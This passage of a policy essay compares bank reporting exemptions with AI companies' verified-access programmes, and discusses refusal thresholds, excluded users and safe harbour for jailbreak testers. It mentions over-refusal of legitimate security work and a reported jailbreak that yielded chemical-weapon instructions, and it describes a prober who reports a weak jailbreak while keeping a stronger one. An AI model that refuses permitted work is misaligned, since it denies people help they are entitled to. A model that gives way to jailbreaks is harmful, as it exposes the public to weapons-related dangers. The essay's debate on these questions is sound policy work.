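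The procedure also does not stop an imitator from collecting harmless-looking pieces over a longer period than the company keeps its records, or through several accounts.

The procedure can also misjudge honest people. In a family that shares one account, the mother might be a pharmacist, the son might be writing a novel, and the father might want to know if some tablets would harm their toddler. Together, their messages would look much like those of the poisoner who kept claiming new professions. A reviewer could clear this up in a minute by asking about the messages, so the company should not send a warning based on the score alone.

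### Customers a bank already knows

US rules let banks exempt some established customers from currency transaction reports (CTRs). Without an exemption, a bank would have to file a CTR every time a supermarket made its nightly $30,000 cash deposit, and investigators would soon learn nothing new from the reports. FFIEC describes two groups of eligible customers. The first is other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the main US stock exchanges and most of their majority-owned subsidiaries. The second is ordinary businesses, along with employers that withdraw cash to pay their staff.

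An ordinary business qualifies if it has had an account at the bank for two months, is organised or registered in the United States, and frequently makes cash transactions above $10,000 (five in a year are enough). The bank can skip the two-month wait if it documents a risk assessment of the customer and reasonably believes that the business has a legitimate reason to use so much cash. The bank then files a single form and reviews the customer at least once a year. FinCEN's *Guidance on Determining Eligibility for Exemption from Currency Transaction Reporting Requirements* (2012) gives banks examples to follow.

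Some businesses can't qualify no matter how long the bank has known the owner, including car dealers, pawnbrokers, casinos, lawyers, accountants and doctors. A business that also does other work can qualify if no more than half its revenue comes from these activities.

An exemption ends only the automatic currency transaction reports (CTRs). The bank must still file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if an exempt customer does something suspicious, and each year it must check how its monitoring applies to the exempt accounts of ordinary businesses. A bank that follows the rules isn't liable for the CTRs it didn't file, so it has little reason to file them defensively.

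This exemption doesn't help the grocer with the insurance policy, because she never deposits more than $10,000 and so can't build up the five large transactions. It helps customers who have already made large deposits openly, but not honest customers whose deposits look like structuring. PYMNTS reports that the Treasury may consider how long a customer has been with the bank when it raises the reporting thresholds, which might help the grocer.

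### Verified users of AI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic expanded similar arrangements for AI users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledged that the company's filters might affect security professionals while it was still adjusting them, and offered these users a way to get access for higher-risk work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

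People who join must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1 they must also log in with a credential stored on a physical device, or return to standard access. The device requirement makes it harder for an attacker to take over a verified person's account.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic runs two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the middle one adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The highest covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews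 each application for this tier with the US government.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a programme for organisations. The table compares three of these programmes with the bank exemption.

| Arrangement | Who can apply | What they must show | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR exemption for ordinary businesses | The bank applies for the customer | An established account and frequent large cash transactions | No CTRs, but SARs continue |
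| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a secure login | Fewer refusals of defensive work |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Identity, the nature of the work, and more evidence for higher tiers | Cybersecurity safeguards only |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that suits the institution | Help with approved research |

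Verification helps with the cases that the rest of the procedure can't solve, where an honest user and an attacker need the same answer. A company should relax its safeguards only in the subject for which it has verified the user. Anthropic, for example, keeps its biology safeguards in place for verified security staff. The company should also keep monitoring verified users for misuse, as banks do with exempt customers. In its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default. A company should never treat users as suspicious because they are unverified.

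Anthropic may withdraw this access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI may suspend biology access without a refund. A security firm that has built its work around verified access could lose more from a mistake than an ordinary user could, so it has an even stronger claim to an explanation and a human review.

### People whom verification leaves out

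The main objection to identity checks is that they favour people with employers, credentials and the right passport. The nursing student can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme by herself, but her university could apply for her, because the approved uses include scientific education supervised by an institution.

Independent security researchers can join Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier if they have a paid plan, but the higher tiers accept only organisations. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work for clients, and a talented newcomer may have none of these.

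Access also depends on location. At launch, only a group of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad. OpenAI's help page for its specialised biology model, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, offers a route for academic labs at US universities. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected a separate OpenAI check on developers to require photo ID from "permitted countries", and IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions. A researcher at a poorly funded hospital abroad could therefore be among the last to get access. If she then tries different wordings because she has no legitimate route, she will look more like a prober.

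This objection is strong enough to limit where companies use verification. They should require it only for answers that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and give everyone else the best safe answer. More precise filters help people who can't get verified. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session, partly because Anthropic now lets all users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits. Companies could also let a teacher, professional body or open-source project vouch for someone for free, though some honest people would still miss out on the restricted answers.

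An identity check also doesn't show what someone intends. William MacPherson was a police officer whose banks knew his name when he made his 32 deposits. The check is still useful because it makes a ban harder to evade and tells investigators whom to look for if something goes wrong.

### People who test safeguards in good faith

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who look for jailbreaks to report may have no clear *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to punish or sue people who follow its rules when reporting flaws. Reports of serious flaws may also get no useful response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

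The confidentiality agreements that approved testers sign can be very broad. Anthropic's agreement on weapons-related jailbreaks forbids testers to disclose even flaws the company has fixed, unless it consents. Its newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid but much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They are also free to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

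A company could protect testers by letting them register a test in advance, or by treating a report made soon after testing as strong evidence of good faith. A malicious prober has little reason to report the jailbreak he plans to use. But he might report a weak one to protect his account and keep a better one for himself, so the company should excuse only the testing that the report describes.

### Where the comparison with banking fails

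Some differences between banks and AI companies call for stricter safeguards and others for more leniency.

A bank can accept the shopkeeper's deposit and report it later, because investigators can freeze the money and the government can give it back. Nobody can recall a dangerous answer once a user has read it, so an AI company that investigates after answering may be too late. The company therefore has to be more careful than a bank before it acts on a request, and it gains less from punishing the user afterwards.

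Banks also know who their customers are, while an AI company may know little more than an email address. Anthropic describes industrial-scale efforts to copy its models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts. Bans are harder to justify under these conditions, because a determined attacker can open another account, while an honest user will probably accept the ban or spend weeks appealing. There is a stronger case for assessing whether an answer is safe to give instead of whether the user is trustworthy, and for verifying identity when the answer is too dangerous to give to a stranger.

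People often reword things in ordinary conversation, so an AI company needs more evidence than a bank before treating repetition as suspicious. Conversations are also more private than deposits, which is another reason to let flags expire.

The cost of one missed case pushes towards strictness, because helping someone build a biological weapon could do far more harm than failing to report a split deposit. A company that weighs the two possible mistakes should refuse when:

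chance that the user is an attacker × extra harm from answering > cost of refusing an honest user

If answering an attacker would do 100 times as much harm as refusing an honest user, the company should refuse once the chance of an attacker rises above about 1%. If answering would do a million times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the company will refuse almost everybody. The harm that matters in this formula is only the *extra* harm from answering, which is small for a figure in any pharmacology textbook. The formula applies to refusing requests, not to banning accounts. Refusing already prevents most of the harm, so the size of the danger is a poor reason to ban someone on weak evidence.

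Finally, an AI company writes the rules, looks for violations and decides who is guilty. In banking, different institutions do these jobs and can correct each other. An appeals court overturned Dewey Taylor's structuring convictions, and the Treasury's auditors exposed the IRS seizures. Anthropic limited Fable 5 without telling users, and changed course because of a public outcry. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped that whole category of refusals, which only Anthropic could decide to do. Companies also grade the jailbreak reports they receive, which gives them a reason to play down serious ones. Having one company do all these jobs is a reason to add outside checks, including published error rates, auditors whom the company can't overrule, and an independent body like the British Ombudsman that can order it to reopen an account.
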